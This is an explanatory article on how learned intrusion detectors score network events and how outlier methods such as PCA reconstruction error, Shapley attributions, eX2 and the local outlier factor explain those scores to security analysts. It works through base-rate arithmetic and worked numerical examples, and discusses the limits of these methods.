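# Explaining machine-learning intrusion alerts to security analysts: outlier scores, alert correlation and their limits

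## What does a learned intrusion detector tell an analyst, and what does it leave out?

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors computers or networks and raises an alert when it finds signs of attack. Traditionally these systems have relied on signatures, which are handwritten descriptions of known attacks. A learned detector gets its decision rule from training data instead. It can flag an attack that nobody has described before, but the analyst usually gets a score and no reason for it. Researchers in explainable intrusion detection try to supply the reason, often by running a second method after the detector has made its decision.

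Judging such a reason requires knowing what information the analyst already has. Following one event from the network to the analyst's screen shows most of that information.

### From packets to an alert

Suppose a machine at 10.0.0.99 probes a server at 10.0.0.100. It sends a SYN packet, which normally opens a TCP connection, to one port after another, but never completes a connection. The server's replies show which services it runs. Security staff call this a SYN scan, and attackers often run one before they try to break in.

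A sensor copies the traffic, and software condenses it into flows. Each flow summarizes one connection, recording the addresses and ports at both ends, how long it lasted, and how many packets and bytes went each way. The flow for a single probe would have a duration near zero and perhaps one small packet in each direction. Flows usually omit any text the packets carried.

The software computes features from the flow, such as the number of bytes sent, and the detector takes these measurements as its input. The neural network that Eriksson and Grov describe in *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022) also used the packets' time-to-live (a counter that caps how many network hops a packet may make) and the TCP window size that the sender announced. The detector combines all the features into one score and raises an alert if the score crosses a threshold. In Eriksson and Grov's network, the score runs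 from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. In *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (2019), a review of anomaly scoring, Zohrevand and Glässer warn that a slightly mistuned threshold can cause a huge number of false alarms or let serious attacks through as normal traffic.

In most organisations the alert then goes to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects alerts and logs from many tools, converts them to a common format, links related ones and ranks the results.

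### Who receives the alert

The people who work through the SIEM's output form a security operations centre (SOC). Some SOCs belong to the organisation they protect, while others are outside companies that monitor many customers at once. They are small teams, typically of two to ten people according to Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*

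Analysts commonly work in three tiers, as described in *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025). Tier 1 analysts check whether an alert is valid, judge its severity and escalate it if necessary. Tier 2 analysts investigate escalated alerts, connect them with other events and try to establish who is behind them. Tier 3 analysts search for threats without waiting for an alert, do forensic work and refine the detection rules.

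Triage is the quick first decision in this chain, when an analyst closes an alert, looks further or escalates it. Failing to act on a real attack and reporting harmless activity are both harmful mistakes. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) describe the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, whose new $1.6 million malware detector raised an alert. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The opposite error is more common. Practitioners told the same researchers that analysts who serve outside customers tend to report anything suspicious, partly for fear of fines or of looking incompetent.

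### A named behaviour and a bare number

Eriksson and Grov built one alert of each kind for reconnaissance traffic. Their signature alert came from Suricata, a widely used open-source detection engine, using a rule that fires when one source sends more than 50 SYN packets within a second. The alert gave the time, category, priority, addresses and ports, and its title identified the traffic as a SYN scan by nmap, a common scanning tool. An analyst who doubts the alert can read the rule and count the packets. The source of a signature, such as a threat report or a piece of known malware, often supplies further context.

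The neural network bases its alert on a score. A score of 0.93, for example, means that the flow fell on the malicious side of the boundary, some way past it. Eriksson and Grov trained the network only on reconnaissance attacks, so a high score at least implied reconnaissance. When a detector has a single output and was trained on many kinds of attack, an analyst cannot infer the type of attack from the score.

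Signatures can be opaque too. Several practitioners interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues complained about commercial tools that hide their logic and offer only a one-sentence description. Others complained about loose rules. One SOC had a customer who sold drop-leaf tables, and every sale set off an alert for SQL injection (an attack that smuggles database commands into a web request), because "drop table" is also a database command. These false alerts are annoying, but anyone who can read the rule can see at once what went wrong, whereas a score of 0.93 doesn't show why the alert fired.

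A detector's score measures different things depending on how the detector was trained. A supervised detector trains on examples labelled as attacks or harmless, and its score reflects how closely an event resembles the labelled attacks. An anomaly detector trains on traffic that its builders assume is normal, and its score reflects how far an event departs from that traffic. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), noted that anomaly detection can catch novel attacks and the abuse of legitimate privileges, but that an attacker may gradually teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Supervised detectors avoid this problem, but they may give a low score to an attack unlike any in their training data, a weakness they share with signatures.

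### Why false alarms dominate

Both kinds of learned detector can raise far more false alarms than real alerts when attacks are rare. For example, a network might carry 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise 95 real alerts and about 1,000 false alarms (0.001 × 999,900) a day. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, would be 95 / 1,095, or about 9%.

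In general, with p for the share of events that are malicious, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate:

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Because p is tiny, (1 − p) × f dominates the denominator. Perfect detection would lift precision in the example only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Changing the false alarm rate has a far larger effect:

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alerts a day | Precision |
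|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

Axelsson considered a small installation that produced 1,000,000 audit records and suffered two intrusions each day, with each intrusion touching ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of the alerts false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts would be real, and he thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off. He had no experiments on security staff, so he based this on studies of operators in power stations and factories.

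The same arithmetic means that a score of 0.9 may not indicate a 90% chance of an attack. Suppose a supervised detector was trained on a data set in which half the flows were attacks, and 90% of the flows it scored 0.9 in that data were attacks. On the network above, harmless flows outnumber attacks 9,999 to one. If each class of traffic otherwise looks the same on the network as in the training data, about one in 1,100 flows with that score is an attack.

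The burden of 1,000 false alarms depends on the SOC. At five minutes each, the day's 1,095 alerts would take 91 hours of work, more than eleven full shifts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in SOCs, cites volumes from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day and takes 1,000 as its baseline for a large enterprise. One detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate would reach that baseline with false alarms alone. The cited volumes probably vary partly because some include everything the tools emit and others include only the alerts that reach a person.

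### What analysts report and what the logs show

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, most of them in Britain. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. The figure in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", which the analyst said the team had to look at anyway. The researchers found their participants through existing contacts and do not claim statistical significance.

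Their more useful finding is that interviewees distinguished false alarms, where no security-related event had happened, from benign triggers, where the rule matched what its author intended but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, a signature for outdated versions of Java keeps firing correctly in a company that has decided to keep its old Java. The researchers concluded that benign triggers made up most of the 99%. Only two of the 20 people surveyed used tools based on machine learning, so the complaints in this study, including those about black boxes, mainly concern conventional products.

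Logs give a firmer picture, though from a single site. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
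| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The precision of this system is 0.01% if only successful break-ins count as real attacks, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Any published precision figure depends on a similar choice, which the figure alone doesn't show. The count of benign triggers is a minimum because the rules for recognising them, which two of the SOC's analysts helped write, were deliberately cautious. Security firms that the SOC had hired to test its defences caused 2.7 million of the benign triggers. The alerts came from a rule engine, not a learned detector, so the rarity of real attacks lowers the precision of hand-written rules too. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts, but nearly 14,000 a day remained for a team of nine. Network alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks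 in the wider study period.

In a newer field experiment, Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 full-time analysts in one European SOC six cases from that SOC's own alerts and asked whether each was a true or false alarm, and why. The analysts chose correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. The sample is small, but the results suggest that an analyst can close an alert correctly without understanding it, which is a problem if someone later has to justify the closure to a customer.

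### The semantic gap

One of Moosmann and colleagues' cases was a port scan much like the one from 10.0.0.99. It generated 15 alerts and 2,034 logged events over four hours, and its source was the organisation's own vulnerability scanner running a scheduled scan. The case was trivial for an analyst with the asset database open, but without it the alerts deserved attention. An intruder running the same tool could produce traffic with the same features, so no score computed from those features can separate the two.

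Network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave this problem its usual name, the semantic gap, in 2010. It is the distance between a detector's result, such as "this flow is statistically unusual", and what that result means for the people running the network. Eriksson and Grov describe it as a gap between the languages of data scientists and security analysts. Translating between those languages can close only part of the gap, because the scanner case shows that some of the meaning was never in the data the detector received.

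Many large deviations from normal activity are harmless. One analyst in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues described being caught out by a customer whose traffic vanished on Fridays because its staff, in a place such as Dubai, kept a different working week. Some attacks also hardly deviate from normal activity. Seven of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined began with a compromise through an existing user account. Zohrevand and Glässer add that adversaries usually try to blend in with normal activity, and that some attacks, such as floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline, are too frequent to look rare. A system that finds anomalies accurately may therefore still miss malicious events.

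A signature names a behaviour, but the analyst still has to work out whether that behaviour is acceptable on that machine on that day. If an explanation consists of feature values, the analyst first has to work out what behaviour they describe.

### Reasons computed after the decision

Some models, such as small decision trees, need no separate explanation, because the path from the top of the tree to the final answer is the reason for that answer. For models too complex to read, researchers use post-hoc explanation, in which a method separate from the decision rule computes a reason after the decision. Many such methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs and can work on any detector.

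A local explanation covers one decision, for example that a flow scored 0.93 mainly because of its time-to-live and window size. A global explanation covers the whole detector, for example that it relies on time-to-live more than on any other feature across all traffic. Most explanation work for SOCs is local because triage deals with one alert at a time. However, Eriksson and Grov were surprised to find that many of their interviewees wanted global explanations too.

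Two older statistical methods recur in this work. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in correlated features. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of events around one event with the density around its nearest neighbours. Both yield an outlier score, which measures how far an event departs from a reference set, and neither needs labelled attacks. Researchers use these scores for three different purposes, and readers can easily misapply evidence about one purpose to another.

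When PCA or LOF is the detector, its outlier score determines whether an alert is raised. When it is a filter, another detector has already raised the alerts, and the score determines which ones an analyst sees. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define filtering as a choice between passing and suppressing each alert, without changing the detection layer. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of noisy detection rules, repeats the criticism that machine learning after detection is an "end of pipe" remedy that takes large quantities of alerts as given. When the score is a justification, it is shown with the alert as evidence that the event is unusual, and no alerts are removed.

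The scan's probes are nearly identical, so their flows lie close together, and Zohrevand and Glässer note that density-based methods can miss tightly clustered anomalies. If LOF gives each probe a low outlier score, the effect depends on how LOF is used. As the detector, LOF raises no alert. As a filter, it removes the neural network's correct alert before anyone reads it. As a justification, it puts a low score next to the alert, and the analyst may close the alert because the flow looks ordinary. The score shows how the decision was made only when LOF is the detector. When a neural network raises the alert, the score describes the event, and the network may have relied on something else.

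## How does principal component analysis show why an event stands out?

Principal component analysis (PCA) can help explain an outlier score because traffic features tend to be correlated. For example, a flow with many packets usually carries many bytes. PCA learns such patterns from a reference set of events and rebuilds each new event from those patterns alone. If the rebuilt event differs a lot from the real one, the event is unusual, and the features that differ most are the proposed explanation.

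### From features to reconstruction error

The calculation has six steps.

1. Standardise the features: subtract each feature's mean in the reference set and divide by its standard deviation. If flows average 20 packets with a standard deviation of 8, a flow with 44 packets gets the value 3. Without this step, features with large units, such as bytes, would swamp the rest.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, which holds the average product of each pair of standardised features. These averages are the correlations: near 1 for features that rise and fall together, and 0 for unrelated ones.
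3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of that matrix. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of features, also known as a principal component, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the reference events along that direction.
4. Keep the few components with the largest eigenvalues and discard the rest.
5. Rebuild each event from the kept components. If x is the standardised event and the columns of P are the kept eigenvectors, the rebuilt event is x̂ = PPᵀx.
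6. Subtract the rebuilt event from the real one, square the difference for each feature, and add up the squares. The total, e = Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², is the reconstruction error.

The method assumes that the kept components describe normal behaviour and the discarded ones contain noise and anomalies. A detector raises an alert when the total error crosses a threshold, and an analyst can read the individual terms of that total to see where the error lies.

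### Three unusual flows

Suppose the features are the number of packets and the number of bytes in a flow, with a correlation of 0.9. The covariance matrix has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. One eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1.9, points in the direction in which both features rise together. The other, with eigenvalue 0.1, points in the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The first component accounts for 95% of the total variance of 2, so keeping only that component looks safe.

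Rebuilding a flow then means replacing both values with their average. The squared error is (packets − bytes)² / 2, which averages 0.1 across the reference set.

| Flow | Packets, bytes | Rebuilt as | Error in packets | Error in bytes | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk transfer | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small-packet flow | (1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Big-packet flow | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

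The bulk transfer is extreme in both features, but in the usual proportion, so its error is zero. An intruder copying a database out of the network in ordinary packets could produce such a flow, and an analyst who saw an error of zero beside the alert might close it as normal. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves that any point the kept components can express has zero error, however far it lies from the normal data.

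The standard remedy is to pair the reconstruction error with a second number, which measures how far an event lies from the centre along the kept components. *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho, 2017) calls the first the Q-statistic and the second the D-statistic. With both, an analyst can tell an unusually large event from one with unusual proportions. D is the sum of the event's squared positions along the kept components, each divided by that component's eigenvalue. For the bulk transfer this gives 18 / 1.9, or about 9.5. If the reference flows follow a normal distribution, about one in 500 scores that high. An intrusion detector by Shyu and colleagues, covered in *Evaluating the Potential of Quantum Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025), also compares two sums with two thresholds.

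Neither the error nor the D-statistic distinguishes a probe in the SYN scan described earlier from an ordinary small flow. A probe has few packets and few bytes, perhaps (−1, −1), so its error is 0 and its D-statistic is about 1. PCA could reveal the scan only through features that span many flows, such as the number of ports one machine has contacted.

PCA reveals an anomaly in the small-packet flow that checks on single features would miss. About 13% of flows in a normal distribution lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so neither value is unusual alone, but together they give an error 45 times the average. The signs of the differences, which squaring removes, show that the flow has more packets than expected for its number of bytes. An analyst can then ask why a machine is sending so many nearly empty packets.

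The big-packet flow has exactly the average number of packets and an abnormal number of bytes, yet each feature receives half of the error. An analyst who trusted this breakdown would spend half the effort on the packet count, which is normal. With two features and one kept component, the split is equal for every possible flow, so it cannot show which feature is abnormal. The problem is smaller in larger groups of correlated features. If ten features all had a correlation of 0.9 with one another and only one strayed from its average, that feature would receive 90% of the error.

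### Tracing anomalies in whole-network traffic

PCA became popular in network monitoring through work on backbones, the large networks that connect other networks. In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004) counted the bytes crossing every backbone link in each ten-minute interval of a week. Each of the 1,008 intervals was an event and each link was a feature, with 49 links on Sprint's European network and 41 on Abilene, an American research network. Four components were enough to describe normal traffic, and the leading ones followed its daily rise and fall. Anomalies that were hard to see in the raw traffic appeared as sharp spikes in the reconstruction error.

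The researchers also wanted to know which route had caused each spike. A route is all the traffic that enters the backbone at one site and leaves at another, and the routing table shows which links it uses. A surge on a route adds traffic to every one of those links. For each route, the researchers estimated how much traffic they would have to remove from its links to bring the network as close as possible to normal, then chose the route for which the remaining error was smallest. This is a stronger explanation than a breakdown by feature because it compares possible causes whose effects are known in advance.

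In Lakhina and colleagues' tests on one week of Sprint traffic, the method detected all nine large anomalies, identified the right route for each, and raised one false alarm in 999 normal intervals. On Abilene traffic, it detected five of six, identified the right route for three of those five, and raised ten false alarms in 1,002 intervals. These figures are approximate because the reference list of anomalies came from a separate analysis of each route's daily and weekly cycles, which sometimes misjudged a spike. The researchers also found that a spike of a given size was harder to detect on busy, variable routes because the kept components tend to align with those routes. The method misses the bulk transfer in the worked example for the same reason.

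Identifying the route does not show whether anyone is attacking. *Characterization of Network-Wide Anomalies in Traffic Flows*, a follow-up by the same researchers that year, found that the anomalies included attacks, outages and flash crowds, which are sudden rushes of legitimate visitors.

Three years later, *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007) made the method look much more fragile. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues ran the original software on a different week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a European research backbone. They replaced byte counts with entropies, which measure how widely traffic spreads over addresses and ports, and then inspected the flagged anomalies by hand.

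Small changes in the number of components kept had a large effect on the share of alarms that were false. With Geant's traffic grouped by the router where it entered, that share ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% as the number of components varied from two to six. With the traffic grouped by link, it rose from 9.2% to 31.6% when the number went from six to eight. The best number also differed between networks. Lakhina and colleagues had kept only the components before the first one that contained a spike of three standard deviations. On Geant's routers, this rule gave two components where three worked best, which tripled the share of alarms that were false. On Abilene's routers, it gave none.

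Large anomalies can also distort what PCA treats as normal. On 15 November 2005, an outage left 75 of Geant's 77 links without a packet, yet PCA flagged fewer than 13% of the links. The outage added so much variance that it became part of the components PCA kept to represent normal traffic. A large enough attack in the reference data could go undetected in the same way, so Ringberg and colleagues recommended removing large anomalies before fitting PCA.

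PCA flags a moment in time, and the researchers found no direct way to trace an alarm from the discarded components to the router responsible. Earlier work had assigned each alarm to the places that contributed most to the measurements at that moment. This rule attributed 70% of alarms on Geant to a single router, and 29% of the routes on Abilene received no alarm all week. An operator following the rule on Geant would keep investigating the same router, whether or not it had caused the trouble.

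The researchers could not estimate how many anomalies PCA missed. They also thought the attribution rule had probably inflated their false alarm count, because they counted a real anomaly as false when the rule pointed to the wrong place. A later paper, *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, responded with a version that uses several measurements from one router. The location of the anomaly is then known, but the analyst still has to work out which measurement was abnormal.

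### Why correlated features share the blame

Chemical engineers, who use PCA to monitor hundreds of sensors in factories, met the same problem and call it smearing. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) showed with algebra that smearing is unavoidable, because the gap between a feature's real and rebuilt values is a weighted sum of all the features. In the two-feature example, the gap for packets is half of packets minus half of bytes, so an abnormal byte count always changes the gap for packets too. This effect tends to grow with the correlation between features, which is also what makes PCA useful.

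They then simulated a process with six sensors driven by three hidden factors. When two sensors failed at once, a breakdown by squared error identified the failed sensors in at most 7% of cases. They advised using PCA to detect the problem and then judging each sensor by its own departure from normal, unless the components have a clear physical meaning.

This advice gives the right answer for the big-packet flow, because its bytes are 3 standard deviations above the mean and its packets are at the mean. Fuentes-García and colleagues tested a version that squares each standardised value and keeps its sign, so the flow gets 0 for packets and 9 for bytes. They compared it with three methods that use the principal components, on simulated data, a model of yeast fermentation, and communications network traffic described by 24 features. To create anomalies with a known cause, they changed one to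 three features until PCA raised an alarm. Reading the features directly matched or beat the other methods in most cases, although on the network traffic its advantage over two of them was too small to matter in practice.

The test probably suits the simpler method, because a feature pushed far from its mean stands out on its own. For the small-packet flow, the simpler method gives scores of 2.25 and −2.25. These scores point to the right features, but neither would look odd to an analyst. The analyst would also need to know that the two features normally move together.

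### Do Shapley values repair the split?

Another repair keeps the reconstruction error but divides it among the features differently. In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) observed that a large error on one feature may come from abnormal behaviour in another, and proposed using Shapley values to divide the error more fairly. Shapley values come from game theory and credit each player with what it adds to a result, averaged over every order in which the players could join.

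To apply the idea, Takeishi estimated the expected error when only some features are known. He treated the data as normally distributed, with the correlations that PCA had found, and used the known features to predict the others. A feature's contribution is then the average change in expected error when its value becomes known. Earlier methods assumed that features were independent, which makes little sense for a detector that looks for broken correlations.

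His main test used data on 387 cars with 11 features, such as weight, engine size and price. He fitted PCA to 300 cars and kept eight components. For each of the other 87, he replaced one feature at a time with that feature's highest value in the test set, which gave 957 artificial anomalies. He then repeated the test with the lowest values. The table shows how often the altered feature ranked first or in the top three in the breakdown.

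| Altered value | Breakdown | Ranked top | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Reconstruction error | 31.6% | 60.5% |
| Highest | Shapley values | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Lowest | Reconstruction error | 27.1% | 47.1% |
| Lowest | Shapley values | 48.4% | 71.0% |

The improvement is large, but the top-ranked feature was still wrong more than half the time. Some of the misses may come from the test's design, since a heavy car is barely abnormal even when given the highest weight in the set. On ten further data sets with real anomalies, the two breakdowns mostly agreed. Nobody knew the true causes of these anomalies, so the agreement does not show which breakdown was better.

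Shapley values barely distinguish packets from bytes in the big-packet flow. Leaving out a constant factor in Takeishi's formula, they assign 2.18 to packets and 2.22 to bytes. If only one of the two counts is known, the model expects the other to match it, so the expected error stays close to its average of 0.1. Nearly all the error appears when both are known, so the method divides it almost equally. The mismatch does belong to the pair, because either lowering bytes by 3 or raising packets by 3 would remove the error. The evidence against bytes is that 3 is an extreme value, but reconstruction error does not penalize extreme values that are in the right proportions.

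Adding a third feature doesn't make Shapley values better than the plain breakdown in this simple setting. When each pair of features is correlated at 0.9, the event (0, 0, 3) has errors of 1, 1 and 4, so the plain breakdown gives the odd feature 67% of the total. Shapley values also rank it first but give it only 60%. They may do better on the car data partly because more components are kept. With eight of 11 kept, every error is a mixture of only three discarded directions, so the plain breakdown can mislead more.

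Shapley values can also be negative. Each feature of the bulk transfer gets about −0.05, because the transfer's error of 0 is below the average of 0.1. Takeishi acknowledged that negative contributions are hard to interpret when the error itself can never be negative.

### eX2: a PCA tool for analysts

In *eX2*, Arnaldo, Lam and Veeramachaneni (2019), of the security company PatternEx and MIT, describe a fuller tool built around PCA. They designed it for threat hunting, which Tier 3 analysts usually do. It scores events, shows the features behind each score, plots them, and suggests similar events to examine.

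The score avoids the choice that had troubled Ringberg and colleagues. The software rebuilds each event repeatedly, first from one component, then from two, and so on up to all p of them, and adds up the weighted gaps:

score(x) = Σⱼ |x − x̂(j)| × v(j), for j from 1 to p

Here x̂(j) is the event rebuilt from the top j components, and v(j) is the fraction of total variance that those components explain. An unusual position along the last component counts many times because it leaves a gap between the event and every rebuilt version except the complete one, while an unusual position along the leading component leaves no gap. In the two-feature example, if |x − x̂(j)| is the length of the gap, the big-packet and small-packet flows each score 0.95 × 2.12, or about 2.0, and the bulk transfer still scores 0.

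Raw scores have different ranges on different data sets, so the researchers fitted the scores with a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve that suits long-tailed data. They replaced each score with the fraction of the distribution at or below it. A normalised score of 0.99 means that about 99% of events score no higher. The paper calls this an outlier probability, but it is a rank and doesn't give the chance that the event is an attack.

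To explain a score, eX2 multiplies each feature's value by its weight in every component and by v(j), adds up the results for each feature, and rescales the totals to sum to 100%. The researchers looked for account takeover, in which a criminal uses someone else's account, in one data set of users' daily activity in an online application. For one outlier in that data, eX2 attributed 58% of the score to the number of credit cards, 18% to changes of address, 11% to failed address checks and 7% to a new IP address.

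These percentages are not shares of the score, because the calculation never uses the gap between the real event and the rebuilt one. Before rescaling, a feature's contribution is its own value times a weight that is the same for every event. Taking absolute values, as the paper's description implies, the contributions in the two-feature example add up to 4.1 for the big-packet flow, which scores 2.0, and 8.3 for the bulk transfer, which scores 0. eX2 would still report a 50–50 split for the bulk transfer. For the big-packet flow, eX2 correctly gives bytes 100% and packets nothing, because it is in effect reading the features directly, much as Fuentes-García and colleagues recommend.

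The plots may be more useful to an analyst than the percentages. For each pair of top-ranked features, eX2 draws a scatter plot of all events, or of 10,000 random ones in large data sets, and marks the outlier in red. The highest-scoring account had used four credit cards and changed its delivery address more than 90 times in a day, which set it far apart from almost all other accounts. An analyst can check this quickly without understanding PCA. Such a plot would also show what is wrong with the small-packet flow, which no single feature reveals.

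When an analyst confirms a threat, eX2 recommends the events closest to it. It measures closeness using only the plotted features, on the reasoning that the analyst has just confirmed that they matter. For the account above, it recommended five more users, all with many address changes and at least one credit card.

Arnaldo and colleagues compared their PCA score with LOF on four data sets. AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

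| Data set | Events | Anomalies | AUROC, LOF | AUROC, PCA | Precision in top 100, LOF | Precision in top 100, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDBC (medical) | 367 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| KDD Cup 1999 (network attacks) | 48,113 | 200 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Credit card fraud | 284,807 | 492 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Account takeover | 317,163 | 318 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

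LOF outperformed PCA on the small medical set, but PCA did better on all three security sets. The researchers do not report LOF's settings, so PCA's lead may partly reflect a poor LOF configuration. The precision figures matter more for an analyst. Of the 318 confirmed takeovers, only two were among the 100 most unusual accounts and seven were among the top 500. Two in 100 is about 20 times the rate expected from picking accounts at random, and the true rate could be higher because the labels were incomplete. A high PCA score is still weak evidence of an attack, even when the explanation beside it is accurate.

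The recommendations improved precision on every data set, most clearly on the credit card and KDD Cup data when analysts could investigate 50 to 200 events. The researchers simulated the analysts by looking up each outlier's true label and counting ten recommended neighbours for every confirmed threat. The experiment therefore supports the neighbour search, but it did not test whether people understand the plots or make better decisions with them.

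### Components without names

PCA remains common in anomaly detection. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses it as a baseline to judge a neural network, and *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction* (2025) divides reconstruction errors among named features to explain anomalies in event logs. Much recent work on intrusion detection uses PCA for other purposes and often loses the explanation of why an event stands out.

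Alhajahmad (2026), in *Learning from the Normal*, used principal component analysis (PCA) to save computation. PCA compressed the 41 features of a standard intrusion data set into 10 components that kept 95.6% of the variance, and it cut the training time of some models by up to 65 to 70%. But each component blends many features, so a detector that works on components cannot directly show an analyst that, say, the byte count was too high. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) suggests that this loss of detail may be unnecessary. There, PCA compressed the detector's input by 80.6% and lowered F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate, by 0.69 percentage points. Selecting original features with an attribution method compressed the input by 85.3% and lowered F1 by 0.68 points, and the features kept their names.

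*ACORN-IDS* (2026) uses PCA as its detector, but applies it to traffic that a neural network has already transformed. An analyst could still split the error by feature, but the features would be numbers inside the network with no agreed meaning. The system sets its threshold two standard deviations above the mean error on clean traffic, which should flag about 2.3% of harmless events if the errors are normally distributed. On the network of a million flows a day described earlier, that would be about 23,000 false alarms a day that analysts could not interpret from the feature errors.

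## How does the local outlier factor show why an event stands out?

PCA fits one pattern to the whole reference set and measures how far each event departs from it, but a real network carries many patterns. Nightly backups may resemble one another to within a few bytes, while web browsing produces flows of every size, so a small departure that means little for a web flow could be remarkable for a backup. The local outlier factor (LOF) therefore compares each event only with the events most like it. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) introduced it in *LOF* for finding rare cases in databases, such as criminal activity in electronic commerce.

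### From distances to a ratio of densities

LOF treats each event as a point whose coordinates are its features. Its one setting, k, is the number of neighbours to compare each event with. The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the k-distance of every point, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. All points within that distance count as neighbours, so a tie can give a point more than k of them. The k-distance is small where points crowd together and large where they are sparse, so nobody has to choose one radius for the whole network.
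2. Compute the reachability distance from the event p to each neighbour o: reach-dist(p, o) = max(k-distance(o), d(p, o)), where d is the ordinary distance. If p lies far from o, this is simply the distance between them. If p lies very close to o, the k-distance of o takes its place. This floor stops tiny, accidental gaps between close points from making the densities swing wildly.
3. Compute the local reachability density: lrd(p) = 1 / (average of reach-dist(p, o) over the neighbours o). A point with a short way to its neighbours sits in a dense place.
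4. Divide: LOF(p) = (average of lrd(o) over the neighbours o) / lrd(p). This step makes the score local, because it sets the density around the event against the density around its neighbours.

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 means that the event's surroundings are about as dense as those of its neighbours. A higher value means the event's surroundings are sparser, and a value below 1 means they are denser.

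### Equal distances, different scores

Suppose a single feature has the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7, and k is 2. The nearest neighbours of point 7 are points 3 and 2, at distances of 4 and 5. Both distances exceed those neighbours' k-distances, so the floor has no effect and the average reachability distance is 4.5. Points 3 and 2 each have reachability distances of 1 and 2, which average 1.5. For point 2, the floor raises the distance to point 3 from 1 to 2. The LOF of point 7 is therefore 4.5 / 1.5 = 3.0, while the other four points each score 1.

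Now take the values 0, 10, 20, 30 and 34. The last point is again 4 away from its nearest neighbour, 30, and 14 away from its other neighbour, 20. The k-distance of point 30 is 10, so the floor raises the distance of 4 to 10, and the average for point 34 is (10 + 14) / 2 = 12. The averages for points 30 and 20 are 12 and 10. The LOF of point 34 is therefore (12/12 + 12/10) / 2 = 1.1, which is close to the ordinary value of 1.

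A rule that flagged any point more than 3 away from its nearest neighbour would treat 7 and 34 alike, and it would also flag every other point in the second set. Breunig and colleagues showed that adjusting such a rule does not always help, using an example with 400 loosely spread points, 100 tightly packed ones, and a stray point just outside the tight group. No setting of the global distance rule they examined could flag the stray point without also flagging points in the loose group.

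### The neighbours as evidence

The local outlier factor (LOF) is a ratio, so a score of 3 means roughly that the event lies three times as far from its neighbours as they lie from theirs. The list of neighbours is more useful evidence, and a tool can print it beside the alert with hosts, times and byte counts. The analyst can then see which traffic the software treated as comparable and reject the comparison. If the neighbours of a suspicious database transfer are last month's backups, the analyst has a specific question to ask about that machine.

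Breunig and colleagues gave an everyday example of this kind of reasoning, using 375 players from Germany's top football league. The third-strongest outlier, with a LOF of 1.67, was Hans-Jörg Butt, the only goalkeeper to score. His seven goals would be unremarkable for a forward, but they stand out when he is compared with other goalkeepers, which a reader can understand without mathematics.

LOF can also detect some events that reconstruction error misses. The bulk transfer in the earlier PCA example had an error of zero, but LOF measures distance in every direction, so a transfer far larger than its nearest neighbours can score high.

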